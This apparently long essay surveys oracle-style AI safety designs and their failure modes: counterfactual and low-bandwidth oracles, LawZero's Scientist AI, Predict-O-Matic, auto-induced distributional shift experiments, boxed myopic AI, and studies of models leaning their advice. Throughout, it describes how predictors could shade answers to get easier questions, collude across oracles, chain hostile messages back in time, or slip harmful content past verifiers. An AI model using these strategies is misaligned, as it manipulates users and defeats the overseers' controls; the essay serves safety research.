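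The engineer with the forty-file patch could ask how many crash reports will arrive in the week after release. If the system erases the answer, the engineer must still release the patch, perhaps to a few volunteers, so that there are crash reports to count. Committing to this in advance is uncomfortable when the patch is suspicious. The arrangement suits expensive checks better. If a full security audit costs too much to run on every patch, the company can ask the oracle how many serious flaws an audit would find, and pay for one only when the system erases the answer.

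Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure, and the toy market shows why. Suppose the company has two counterfactual oracles and publishes the second one's forecast whenever the system erases the first one's. The first oracle's reward then depends on a profit that the second's forecast has influenced. If the second forecasts 6, the profit is 7.8, and the first learns to forecast 7.8. If each oracle is the other's backup, each must learn to forecast 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, so both end up at 10.5 and the erasures achieve nothing.

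Hudson and Treutlein describe the same problem between companies. If OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other's answer, and only a self-fulfilling forecast is stable. A single company can also cause this problem by accident. Its staff will want an answer to every question, so when an answer is erased, they may ask the question again in different words. To forbid this, somebody has to decide when two questions are the same.

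Holtman proposes a version that never actually erases an answer, so nobody has to go without a forecast. The oracle works out its answer as if people were going to see a blank screen, and then people see the answer. But the oracle must learn how people behave in front of a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Real erasures would provide this evidence directly, but only by leaving people without a forecast. Holtman suggests that the oracle could learn instead from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little as a blank screen would. This version doesn't solve the second-oracle problem either, because people in the imagined world may turn to another oracle when their screen stays blank.

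### A thousand dollars for good questions

A counterfactual oracle is so restricted that its uses weren't obvious. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 on an online forum for questions that would be both safe and useful. The announcement gave an example of how a promise can turn a request for advice into a question about a measurable event. Suppose a funder has to choose among a million research projects. The funder promises that, if an erasure happens, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival.

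Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) gave the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles to Wei Dai, for several entries that used the oracle to get the results of human work before anyone had done it. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If an erasure happens, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the oracle's text resembles the most popular ones. If there is no erasure, the researchers can immediately read roughly what they would have written. Wei Dai noted that the oracle might produce text that exploits a weakness in the similarity program, in which case a cruder measure might be safer. Wei Dai and William_S shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth oracles, Wei Dai for using the oracle to predict crime and William_S for using it to criticise plans.

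A further $150 went to a participant called cousin_it for finding a flaw. cousin_it had suggested a very general question, which asks what message people would want to send back from a week later if the oracle's answer were erased. The oracle predicts the message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. If people in that later week are also reading oracles, their message can include what those oracles reported from the week after, and information can travel back from ten weeks ahead, one week at a time. If somebody builds a hostile AI in the tenth week, it can write the last message in the chain. Each oracle will then pass the message on because it predicts accurately, even if it has no hostile aim itself. The message could even help to bring about the hostile AI that wrote it.

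Another participant replied that the hostile AI would need an unusual motive. The people who read the message live in a world where the erasure didn't happen, so the AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in a different one. This argument makes the scenario less likely, but relying on it seems unwise when so little is known about what such an AI would care about.

The remedy proposed in the discussion is that whenever an erasure occurs for an oracle that predicts N days ahead, people stop using oracles for N days, and "erasure insurance" compensates customers for the wait. The world that the oracle predicts then contains no new oracle answers, so no message can come from more than N days ahead. This extends Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule from repeated questions to all questions. The remedy can't stop a hostile AI that appears within the N days, and a single company that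 keeps its own oracle running could restart the chain of messages for everyone else. All of this applies to oracles far more accurate than any that exist, since a predictor that gets the message half right will garble it within a few steps.

### What training leaves open

So far we have assumed that training on a reward produces an oracle that pursues that reward. Hudson and Treutlein question this. They consider a model trained on historical data, in which no outcome depended on the model's forecasts. Training could produce a model that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its forecast, or one that predicts what would happen if it made no forecast. Both get the same score on every training example, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. Their forecasts start to differ only when people read them.

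Training with erasures adds the right kind of example, but it may still allow unwanted aims. Hudson and Treutlein compare a counterfactual oracle to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Likewise, an oracle can predict what would happen if nobody read its answer while knowing that people probably will read it.

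They do see some grounds for optimism. An honest model only has to estimate the probabilities and report them, while one that maximises its score also has to work out which report would score best. The honest policy is simpler and does equally well in training, so training may tend to find it. But they conclude that an oracle that ignores all of its own influence is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make it more likely.

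### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has been trying to build a predictor of this kind since 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asks whether it is still wise to imitate human intelligence as machines approach human competence, and proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own. He started LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* objects that developers train current assistants to please people, which teaches them to "care" about the consequences of what they say.

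Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed collection of data. The data separate facts from claims. For example, the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is a fact that the Society said this, but the acceleration itself is only a hypothesis, to which the Predictor should give a very low probability. The hope is that a model trained to explain what people write will be less likely to adopt their goals than a model trained to write like them.

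The requirement of "consequence-invariant" training addresses self-fulfilling answers. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. For example, developers couldn't choose between two saved versions by checking which one's public forecasts had turned out better. This is stricter than the counterfactual oracle's training, which scores a forecast against later events, but only if nobody has read it. Events after the Predictor's release can be used only in the data for a later model.

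The Predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, because it treats the publication of a forecast as an event with effects. In the toy market, it could predict that the company will earn 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 7.8 if somebody publishes 6. Separate software, called the Scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a forecast that remains correct after people read it. In this market that forecast is 10.5, the same number the naive predictor drifted to. But when several forecasts would come true, the Scaffold, unlike the naive predictor, has to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. It can also release nothing.

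Hudson and Treutlein had already noted that choosing the forecast that is better for humanity requires somebody to specify what is better, which is the problem oracles were supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues agree that defining harm is very hard and leave the definition to the designers. Moving the decision into readable code is still an improvement, since people can at least see and change the criterion.

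One of the paper's examples shows how much a perfectly accurate predictor could do without such a safeguard. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor published, as long as that is between a quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number almost anywhere without making an error. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two directions symmetrically. If it pushes the number up at −5, it must push it down equally hard at 5, so it can't steer towards 7 from both sides. The paper acknowledges that it could still steer towards 0, because that pattern is symmetrical.

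Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even though a guardrail blocks answers it judges too risky. The chance is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines if one assumes that C exists. The strength of the guarantee depends on the sizes of C and R, and the authors say that neither can be directly computed in practice.

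They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, harm requires a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale, but the figure is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. A neural network that has learned one wrong rule, such as that gentle flattery is harmless, may make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Training could produce such a rule without anybody rewarding its consequences. The argument for a small R needs some evidence that such shared mistakes are rare, and so far it rests on informal reasoning.

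The theorem also covers only one Predictor at a time. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the guarantee holds when several interact, a situation that caused problems for the counterfactual oracle. They don't yet have a finished method for separating facts from claims in the data, and they exclude deliberate misuse and attacks through hostile questions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

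Money for those experiments is now available. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to develop the system. But the only research LawZero lists is an experiment on whether existing language models notice disturbances to their internal activity, and papers describing Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers are still building the system. The 128-neuron network that forecasts the profits of 26 imaginary companies remains the clearest working example of a predictor trained to ignore the effects of its answers.

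## Predictors that influence what they are asked next

The counterfactual oracle has to be episodic, meaning that it optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that optimizes its total score over many questions can also raise that total by getting easier questions.

Suppose the company scores an AI's forecasts about patches by squared error. If an outcome has a 50% chance, even the best forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25. If it has a 95% chance, the best forecast has an expected penalty of about 0.05. Shading the first answer by 20 percentage points adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the AI's expected penalty. But if the shaded answer leads the engineer to ask next about the 95% outcome instead of the 50% one, it reduces the expected penalty on that second question by about 0.20. The AI gets a lower total penalty by answering the first question less accurately, and the engineer still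 believes that they chose both questions freely.

Abram Demski dramatised this kind of worry in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which a company's staff argue about what their general-purpose predictor will learn to do. The argument has four premises. People judge the system by its accuracy over many questions. Some questions are easier than others. The system's answers affect what people ask next, and what the world is like when they ask it. Training strengthens whatever improves the total score, including effects that work through later questions. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise.

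### Does training reward it?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that ordinary training gives a predictor no such incentive. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs for past situations match the recorded outcomes, so the model can't improve its score by changing those outcomes. John_Maxwell also doubted that a predictor would treat itself as special. If a forecasting machine in the company's office appears in its data, the predictor will look for patterns in that machine's behaviour as it would with anything else. To predict its own next answer in full detail, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. The post offered $100 for a crisp explanation of what could still go wrong.

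A commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that this reply depends on the data being fixed. If the company lets the system make forecasts, waits, and then trains it on what happened, the forecasts help produce the data. Finnveden expected this to favour models that take their own effects into account, and thought developers might end up training this way while believing they were still doing supervised learning. John_Maxwell agreed that rewarding the system this way would be closer to reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns from the rewards, and said the post was about a different design.

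A little calculus helps to show where the two positions part. Let L₁ and L₂ be the penalties on two questions, a₁ the first answer, q₂ the next question and θ one of the model's parameters. A small change in θ changes the total penalty at the rate

∂L₁/∂θ + ∂L₂/∂θ + (∂L₂/∂q₂)(∂q₂/∂a₁)(∂a₁/∂θ).

The last term is the effect of the first answer on the difficulty of the next question. Gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves this term out in supervised learning because it takes each question as given. In the patch example, it corrects the model for the 0.04 penalty from shading but ignores the 0.20 benefit from an easier next question. This remains true when the training data come from live use, so John_Maxwell's conclusion covers more cases than Finnveden allowed. But the term comes back if another part of the process compares whole models by their total scores, as when a developer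 runs ten versions for a month and keeps the most accurate one.

### Learners that changed their own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, looked for this effect in very simple learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They built two tests in which a learner could improve its score either by doing the task properly or by causing such a shift.

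In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on B but makes A fully predictable a round later. A learner passes if it keeps guessing zero instead of making the next question easier.

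The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating scores half a point less than defecting in the current round but adds one point to the next. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current round's score, so they should defect. Cooperation is therefore a sign that a learner has learned to pursue the delayed benefit.

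Learners almost always passed both tests with ordinary training. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs a group of learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Larger groups and more frequent replacement made failure more common. The scoring and tasks stayed the same, and each learner still updated on the current round alone. But the replacement step kept whichever learners were doing well, including some that were doing well because of what they had given up in earlier rounds.

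Learners failed even when they were replaced after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also plays a part. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is now collecting the reward for that earlier cooperation. They tested this without replacing learners, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it was set to give future rewards no weight.

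In the main version of the dilemma test, the learner's entire policy was one adjustable number, its chance of defecting. Such a learner can't plan and has no representation of a next round. Selection still produced behaviour that looks like an investment in easier conditions. So if a model's answers keep leading to easy questions, an engineer can't conclude that the model intended this. It would also be unwise to feel reassured because the model shows no sign of a plan.

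The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner sacrifices something now, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that small groups with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. A company could try something similar by having a different model answer each question in a session.

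Context swapping worked poorly in a larger simulation of a news recommender. Showing simulated users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built both effects into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real news sites drive their readers away. It adds to the tests by showing that the way developers select models can enlarge such effects even when the definition of accuracy stays the same. This is a good reason for the Scientist AI rule against choosing between saved versions by how well their public forecasts turned out.

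### Questions in a row and questions inside questions

Wei Dai and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had discussed a related problem in the comments on *Contest*, the announcement of the $1,000 prize for oracle questions. They were discussing an entry by a participant called evhub, in which a counterfactual oracle predicts how a human would answer a hard question with the oracle's help on smaller ones. If an erasure happens, a human answers the question with that help, and a program compares the human's answer with the prediction.

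Dai asked whether the oracle might slant its answers to the smaller questions to make the human's final answer easier to predict. Suppose the main question is whether the engineer will reject the patch, and one of the smaller questions is what line 412 does. If the oracle honestly answers that the line probably does nothing harmful, the engineer could still decide either way. The oracle could make rejection nearly certain, and therefore easy to predict, by falsely answering that the line sends the stored passwords abroad. Another participant described an extreme version, in which the oracle answers every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that same argument. If the argument works, the human's answer matches the oracle's at every level.

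Christiano replied that if the oracle optimizes only its performance on the current question, it has no incentive to do this. If it optimizes its performance more broadly, the problem isn't specific to evhub's scheme, because an oracle that gets two ordinary questions in a row could also use its first answer to get an easier second question.

Dai thought that the two arrangements still differed. When questions come one after another, the answer to question 1 may change which question comes next, but it doesn't help the oracle with any particular question. When one question is nested inside another, the answer to the inner question changes the correct answer to the main one. An oracle that wants to do well on a fixed set of questions could therefore gain from manipulation only when the questions are nested. Dai also worried about "simulation warfare", in which one oracle influences another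 that is trying to predict it, for example by making the predictor suspect that it is inside a simulation.

Christiano objected that the answer to question 1 can also affect the correct answer to question 2. If the engineer first asks whether the patch is safe and then asks how many companies will have installed it by Friday, an alarming first answer changes how many install it. Dai had assumed that each question would include a full history of earlier questions and answers, which the later oracle would take as given. But Dai then noticed that an oracle that had escaped its box could supply a false history.

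The distinction seems useful, though not as clean as Dai first hoped. It matters most when a company uses a model's answers to grade other answers by the same model, as in evhub's scheme. To keep the two apart, a questioner can have a person or a program settle the main question without consulting the oracle, but this gives up the oracle's help, which made the scheme attractive.

Christiano also called the whole line of argument "a doomed game", because training might not produce an oracle that pursues its reward. Christiano wanted arguments about which models training would actually select, which Krueger and colleagues later tested on a small scale. For example, evhub proposed removing the incentive by subtracting from each question's penalty the average penalty on the other questions, so that the oracle's answers couldn't all gain together. This removes the incentive on paper, but the subtracted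 number doesn't depend on the answer to the question itself, so gradient descent would make exactly the same adjustments with or without it and produce the same model.

A similar conflict of interest arises when someone uses forecasts to make a decision. The engineer might ask how likely a crash is if the patch goes out today, and how likely it is if they wait a week. They will only see the outcome of the option they choose. If the result of waiting is much easier to predict, an AI that aims to score well on accuracy can exaggerate the danger of releasing today, so that the engineer waits and the exaggerated forecast is never checked. Hudson shows in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the incentive to steer the decision disappears when several agents compete in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is another's loss. This is probably because an easily predicted outcome helps all the competitors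 equally, so none of them gets ahead by bringing it about. The agents must actually compete for this to work, and copies of a single model may not.

### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a design meant to give an AI no reason to seek power in the outside world. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens and sets any remaining rewards in that episode to zero. The AI chooses its text to maximise the reward from the current episode only, and that text can affect the outside world only after those rewards are settled.

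In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe an AI that learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over its side of the conversation for some episodes. The AI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot. They prove that the probability of these calls shrinks towards zero, and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

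But a reward is also a number in the computer's memory, and the AI could come to believe that this number is what counts and that somebody might alter it later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience fits this belief just as well as the true one. The AI would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that ends with a person or machine changing the number.

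Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour explanations that need little memory. It considers many programs that could be producing its observations. Each can do unlimited calculation between episodes but has only ℓ cells of memory during one. The AI gives each program an initial probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program in which events outside the room affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. If β is 0.01, three extra cells make a program's initial probability a million times lower.

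Their main safety theorem concerns "benign" world-models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on any effects that the AI's actions in that episode have outside the room. They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The programs that the AI considers must include the true world, which makes the list so long that nobody could run the algorithm in practice. The theorem also assumes that any accurate program that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this by reporting that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which is relevant but weak evidence for a claim about every possible program. The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before the AI becomes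 harmless, and one bad episode before then could be enough to cause harm.

The sealed room also doesn't stop the AI from influencing later questions within an episode. An operator may ask several questions before leaving, and the AI adds up the rewards from all of them, so it can skew its first answer to get an easier second question. Allowing only one question per episode would prevent this, but it would also rule out follow-up questions, as resets do.

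Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI will try to be convincing, and will be correct only as far as the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. They don't regard this as dangerous, because people can notice bad answers and adjust the set-up. That seems too relaxed in the engineer's case, since the engineer leaves the room with a convincing answer and sends the patch to every company that uses the program. Even with no reason to plant a flaw, the AI would have an incentive to sound certain about code it had misjudged.

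### Advice that leans

Present-day models can influence their users even when they have no incentive to affect the next question. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and trust in AI. The researchers first made each model pick a side, six times per question. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or to advise a user who faced the decision in real life. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to the side it supported.

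Each question produced two scores, one when the user agreed with the model and one when the user disagreed. Positive scores mean the reply supported the model's own side. The average of the two scores measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference measures the influence of the user's. If a model scores +3 when the user agrees and +1 when the user disagrees, its own influence is 2 and the user's is 1. A model that simply follows the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4.

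When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued whichever side they were given. The user's pull averaged 3.87, and the pull of the models' own positions was close to zero. When a user wanted to think a question through, the models' own positions showed in their replies. They criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies if they had picked the other side, but in only 16% if they had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, they did not mention their own view.

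On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

In each of the three models whose parameters they could inspect, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that indicated whether the model agreed with the user. Shifting this pattern in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three. In Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, the average score fell from +1.29 to −1.76. The same shift had almost no effect when the models were arguing for an assigned side.

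This is fairly strong evidence that a model's own position can shape its advice, but not that the model has a motive to influence anyone. Evidence of a motive would be, for example, a model changing its advice when doing so would get it easier questions or some other benefit, which Pradhan and colleagues didn't test. They also had no human participants, so they measured how far the advice leaned, but not how much it influenced users or what users would have asked next.

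The results suggest that the engineer would do better to ask for the strongest cases for and against the patch than to ask what to do. These models argued either side at full strength when told to, which gives the engineer two sets of claims to check. A model hiding a flaw could still leave it out of both.

### A model's own earlier answers

The questioner is not the only one whom an answer affects. A chatbot's earlier replies stay in the conversation, and the model reads them again before it produces the next one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 models of different sizes. (This is Marcus Armstrong of the University of Houston, not the Armstrong who wrote about oracles.)

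The experiment used yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to one question, asked another about the same subject, and compared the results over 3,600 ordered pairs of questions. Changing that word shifted the probability of a later "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in one very small model.

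The direction of the shift was much less consistent. In Mistral's base model, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely in 93% of pairs. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it did so in only 19% of pairs and usually made a later "Yes" less likely. One version of Qwen went from 12% to 81% when Armstrong instructed it to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey participant. Removing a single pattern of internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, although in a few models it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own.

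Armstrong wrote the first answers instead of letting the models produce them, and used short opinion questions about everyday subjects, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a long discussion of code. The engineer can't correct for it by assuming that a model tends to be consistent, because a "yes" about the date handling could push the answer about line 412 either way. They can avoid the effect by asking about line 412 in a new session, or measure it by asking the same questions in a different order.

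## Answers limited to yes or no: how much help and how much influence fit in ten bits

The 2012 Oracle AI paper suggested restricting an oracle to very short answers. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the suggestion into their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle.

### A list of harmless answers

Before asking a question, people write a list L of allowed answers and check that none could lead to the oracle's release. The oracle can only pick from this list. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than K. Nobody knows what K is, and it depends on who or what receives the message, since even a single "yes" is dangerous if an automatic system acts on it. A cautious designer will therefore choose a very short list, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no".

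The reward defines the rest of the question. Suppose L contains 26 companies, and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. A suitable reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of answers on the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company actually achieves. The oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.96 for the runner-up and 0 for the worst.

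People read every answer from this oracle, so it lacks the counterfactual oracle's protection against self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If ∅ stands for a blank answer, the condition is

arg max 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max 𝔼(R(o′)).

The left side is the answer that would score best if people saw only a blank, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people read it. Suppose that, without a forecast, companies would earn profits of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25, and people ask which will earn the most. If naming a company adds 0.5 to its profit, the only correct answer is the company that was already on top. If naming a company adds 3, the companies that would have earned 23 or 24 would also come out on top if named. There are then three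 correct answers, and the oracle's choice determines which one comes true.

The engineer's question about whether line 412 opens a network connection easily passes this test. The question "Will this patch cause crashes in its first week?" fails it, because if the oracle answers "yes", the engineer holds the patch back and there are no crashes, and if it answers "no", the engineer releases the patch and it may cause many.

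The reward must also be episodic, because answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust any 5-bit message, which is a choice from a list of 32, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but the two halves can combine into 1,024 messages, and the designers have checked only 32. For example, "delete" and "backups" might each be harmless alone. If being released would bring both oracles a high reward, each has a reason to supply its half of a dangerous message, and they may not need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do.

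The solution to collusion is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. If the question is which of 1,024 files contains a fault, an oracle can name a group of 32 files, and a test can confirm that the fault is in that group. People then reward that oracle and shut it down before asking another oracle which of the 32 files contains the fault. But sometimes nobody can check the first answer on its own. The first oracle's reward then remains undecided until the second has replied, so collusion is possible again. The same problem arises if a single oracle answers both questions and tries to maximize its total reward.

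### Problems with only one acceptable answer

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to get long answers safely out of an AI that can only send one bit at a time. The post describes the AI as a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy human civilisation, but wants even more to be set free in another world rather than destroyed. The bottle's owner wants a proof of some theorem. The genie gives its proof to a filter, a program that checks proofs, and the owner frees the genie if the proof is valid and destroys it otherwise.

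If the filter let every valid proof through, the genie could look for one that also contained a threat or some other harmful message. So the filter reveals only whether it received a valid proof. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, because otherwise the genie could send information by choosing when to reply. Because the filter checks the proof, the genie can't fake a "yes" and can affect the answer only by whether it provides a valid proof.

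The owner can recover the whole proof by asking a new genie each question. The first questions are whether the genie can find a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, then 00, and so on. This takes about two questions per bit. If every genie does its best, the owner gets the shortest proof that the genies can find, or the first in order if several are equally short, so no genie chooses among the valid proofs.

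Christiano also sketches a faster method, which needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. Finding the right length by repeated halving takes about 40 questions, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which rules out half of all possible proofs. It takes about 40 more questions to find how many conditions leave just one proof that the genie can supply. The filter can then let the entire proof through, because the genie has no other proof to choose.

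In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating, since each can predict that the others face the same choice. For example, they could all deny having a proof until the questions reached a proof that contained a harmful message. Christiano replied that every genie that held back would be sacrificing itself, which a genie that cared most about its own release would never do. The scheme therefore depended on building an AI with exactly those preferences and being able to prove how it would behave. Christiano later added a note to the post saying, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

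It is still useful to distinguish questions with one acceptable answer from those with several. Christiano's companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, explains that if a problem has a unique answer that software can verify, and people see only verified output, the AI can only supply the answer or refuse. If several answers would pass, it gains influence by choosing among them. For example, "Which line of this patch opens a network connection?" may have one answer, which the engineer can check, while "How should we fix it?" has thousands, some of which will introduce a new fault.

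An AI can still steer people by refusing to answer, as the 2012 paper pointed out about the answer "undetermined". *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), a forum post that combines Christiano's idea with interactive proofs, calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. The post suggests testing different AIs on problems of varying difficulty to catch one that is holding back, and deciding in advance which question will follow each possible response.

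### A limit on the harm

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't estimate how much harm a hostile oracle could do if somebody has misjudged the list, but an upper limit follows from elementary probability.

Suppose the trusted party asks k yes-or-no questions, but a coin flip decides each answer. The trusted party doesn't know this and acts on the answers as usual. Let p be the probability that the session ends in harm. Now let a hostile model answer instead, and let h be the probability of harm. Whatever the model would answer to a given question, a coin gives the same answer half the time, so the coin matches all k of the model's answers with probability 1/2^k. Whenever it does, the trusted party sees the same answers and does the same things. The coin must therefore cause harm at least 1/2^k times as often as the model does. So p ≥ h/2^k, or

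h ≤ 2^k × p.

If k is 10 and p is one in a million, h is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

This holds however intelligent the model is. Even if it has complete information about the engineer's habits, and information about the patch that nobody else has, ten coin flips will match its ten answers once in 1,024 sessions on average. But the derivation requires three assumptions.

The model must have no way to send information other than its yes-or-no answers. If it can also refuse to answer, each question has three possible responses, so the comparison is with a three-way random draw and the multiplier rises from 1,024 to 59,049. With p still at one in a million, the limit becomes about 6%. If the model could also control its response times, the limit would be higher still.

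The limit is also per task. A company that runs a thousand separate tasks a day, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, could have about one harmful outcome a day. If the model can spread one plan over several tasks, the bits add up as they did for the two oracles, and ten tasks give it 100 bits.

Finally, somebody has to measure p. Being 95% confident that p is below one in a million takes about three million coin-flip sessions without any harm. A human engineer can't do that many, but a program or a small AI model can, and the dangerous model doesn't have to run. If the questioner always reacts to the same answers in the same way, the testers can instead run it on all 1,024 sequences of ten answers and inspect the results. If none is harmful, no model can cause harm on that task through those answers. The testers have to be able to recognise harm, and they have to repeat the test for every new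 task.

The limit protects the engineer much less than the figure of 0.1% suggests. Suppose 2% of patches are bad, and the engineer approves a patch only if all ten answers are favourable. If the answers came from coin flips, the engineer would approve one patch in 1,024, so p is 2% divided by 1,024 and the limit on h is 2%. A hostile model can reach this limit by giving ten favourable answers to every patch, and the company would then be no safer than if the engineer approved everything unread. Short answers protect against actions that the engineer would almost never take, such as pasting an unfamiliar command into a terminal, but they give no such protection when the harmful action is one of the two that the engineer is already considering.

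Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a proposal for AI systems that choose actions, follows the same arithmetic. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action, which may be strange and destructive. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. It is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted source to take any particular action, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's. Setting q to 1/1,024 gives the same multiplier as ten yes-or-no answers.

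A quantilizer's guarantee depends on developers building it to choose at random from the top fraction, but a limit on answers works even if the model chooses its answers to cause as much harm as possible, as long as the software enforces the limit. With p at one in a million, both guarantees disappear at about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

### Haiku asks Opus ten questions

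Ten bits could also be too few to help. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much a weak model gains from ten yes-or-no answers by a strong one. They were studying data compression, but they mention security as an application. If a company strictly limits how much data can leave the computers that run its best model, a thief can't smuggle out the model's parameters. The best model might then send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the replies that users see.

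The weak model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the strong one was Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Haiku first tried to solve a problem by itself, then wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a certain step was correct. Opus answered them, and Haiku used the answers to revise its solution. The published algorithm allows Haiku to ask one question at a time and revise after each answer, but in the main experiment Haiku wrote all ten at once, so Opus's answers couldn't affect its later questions.

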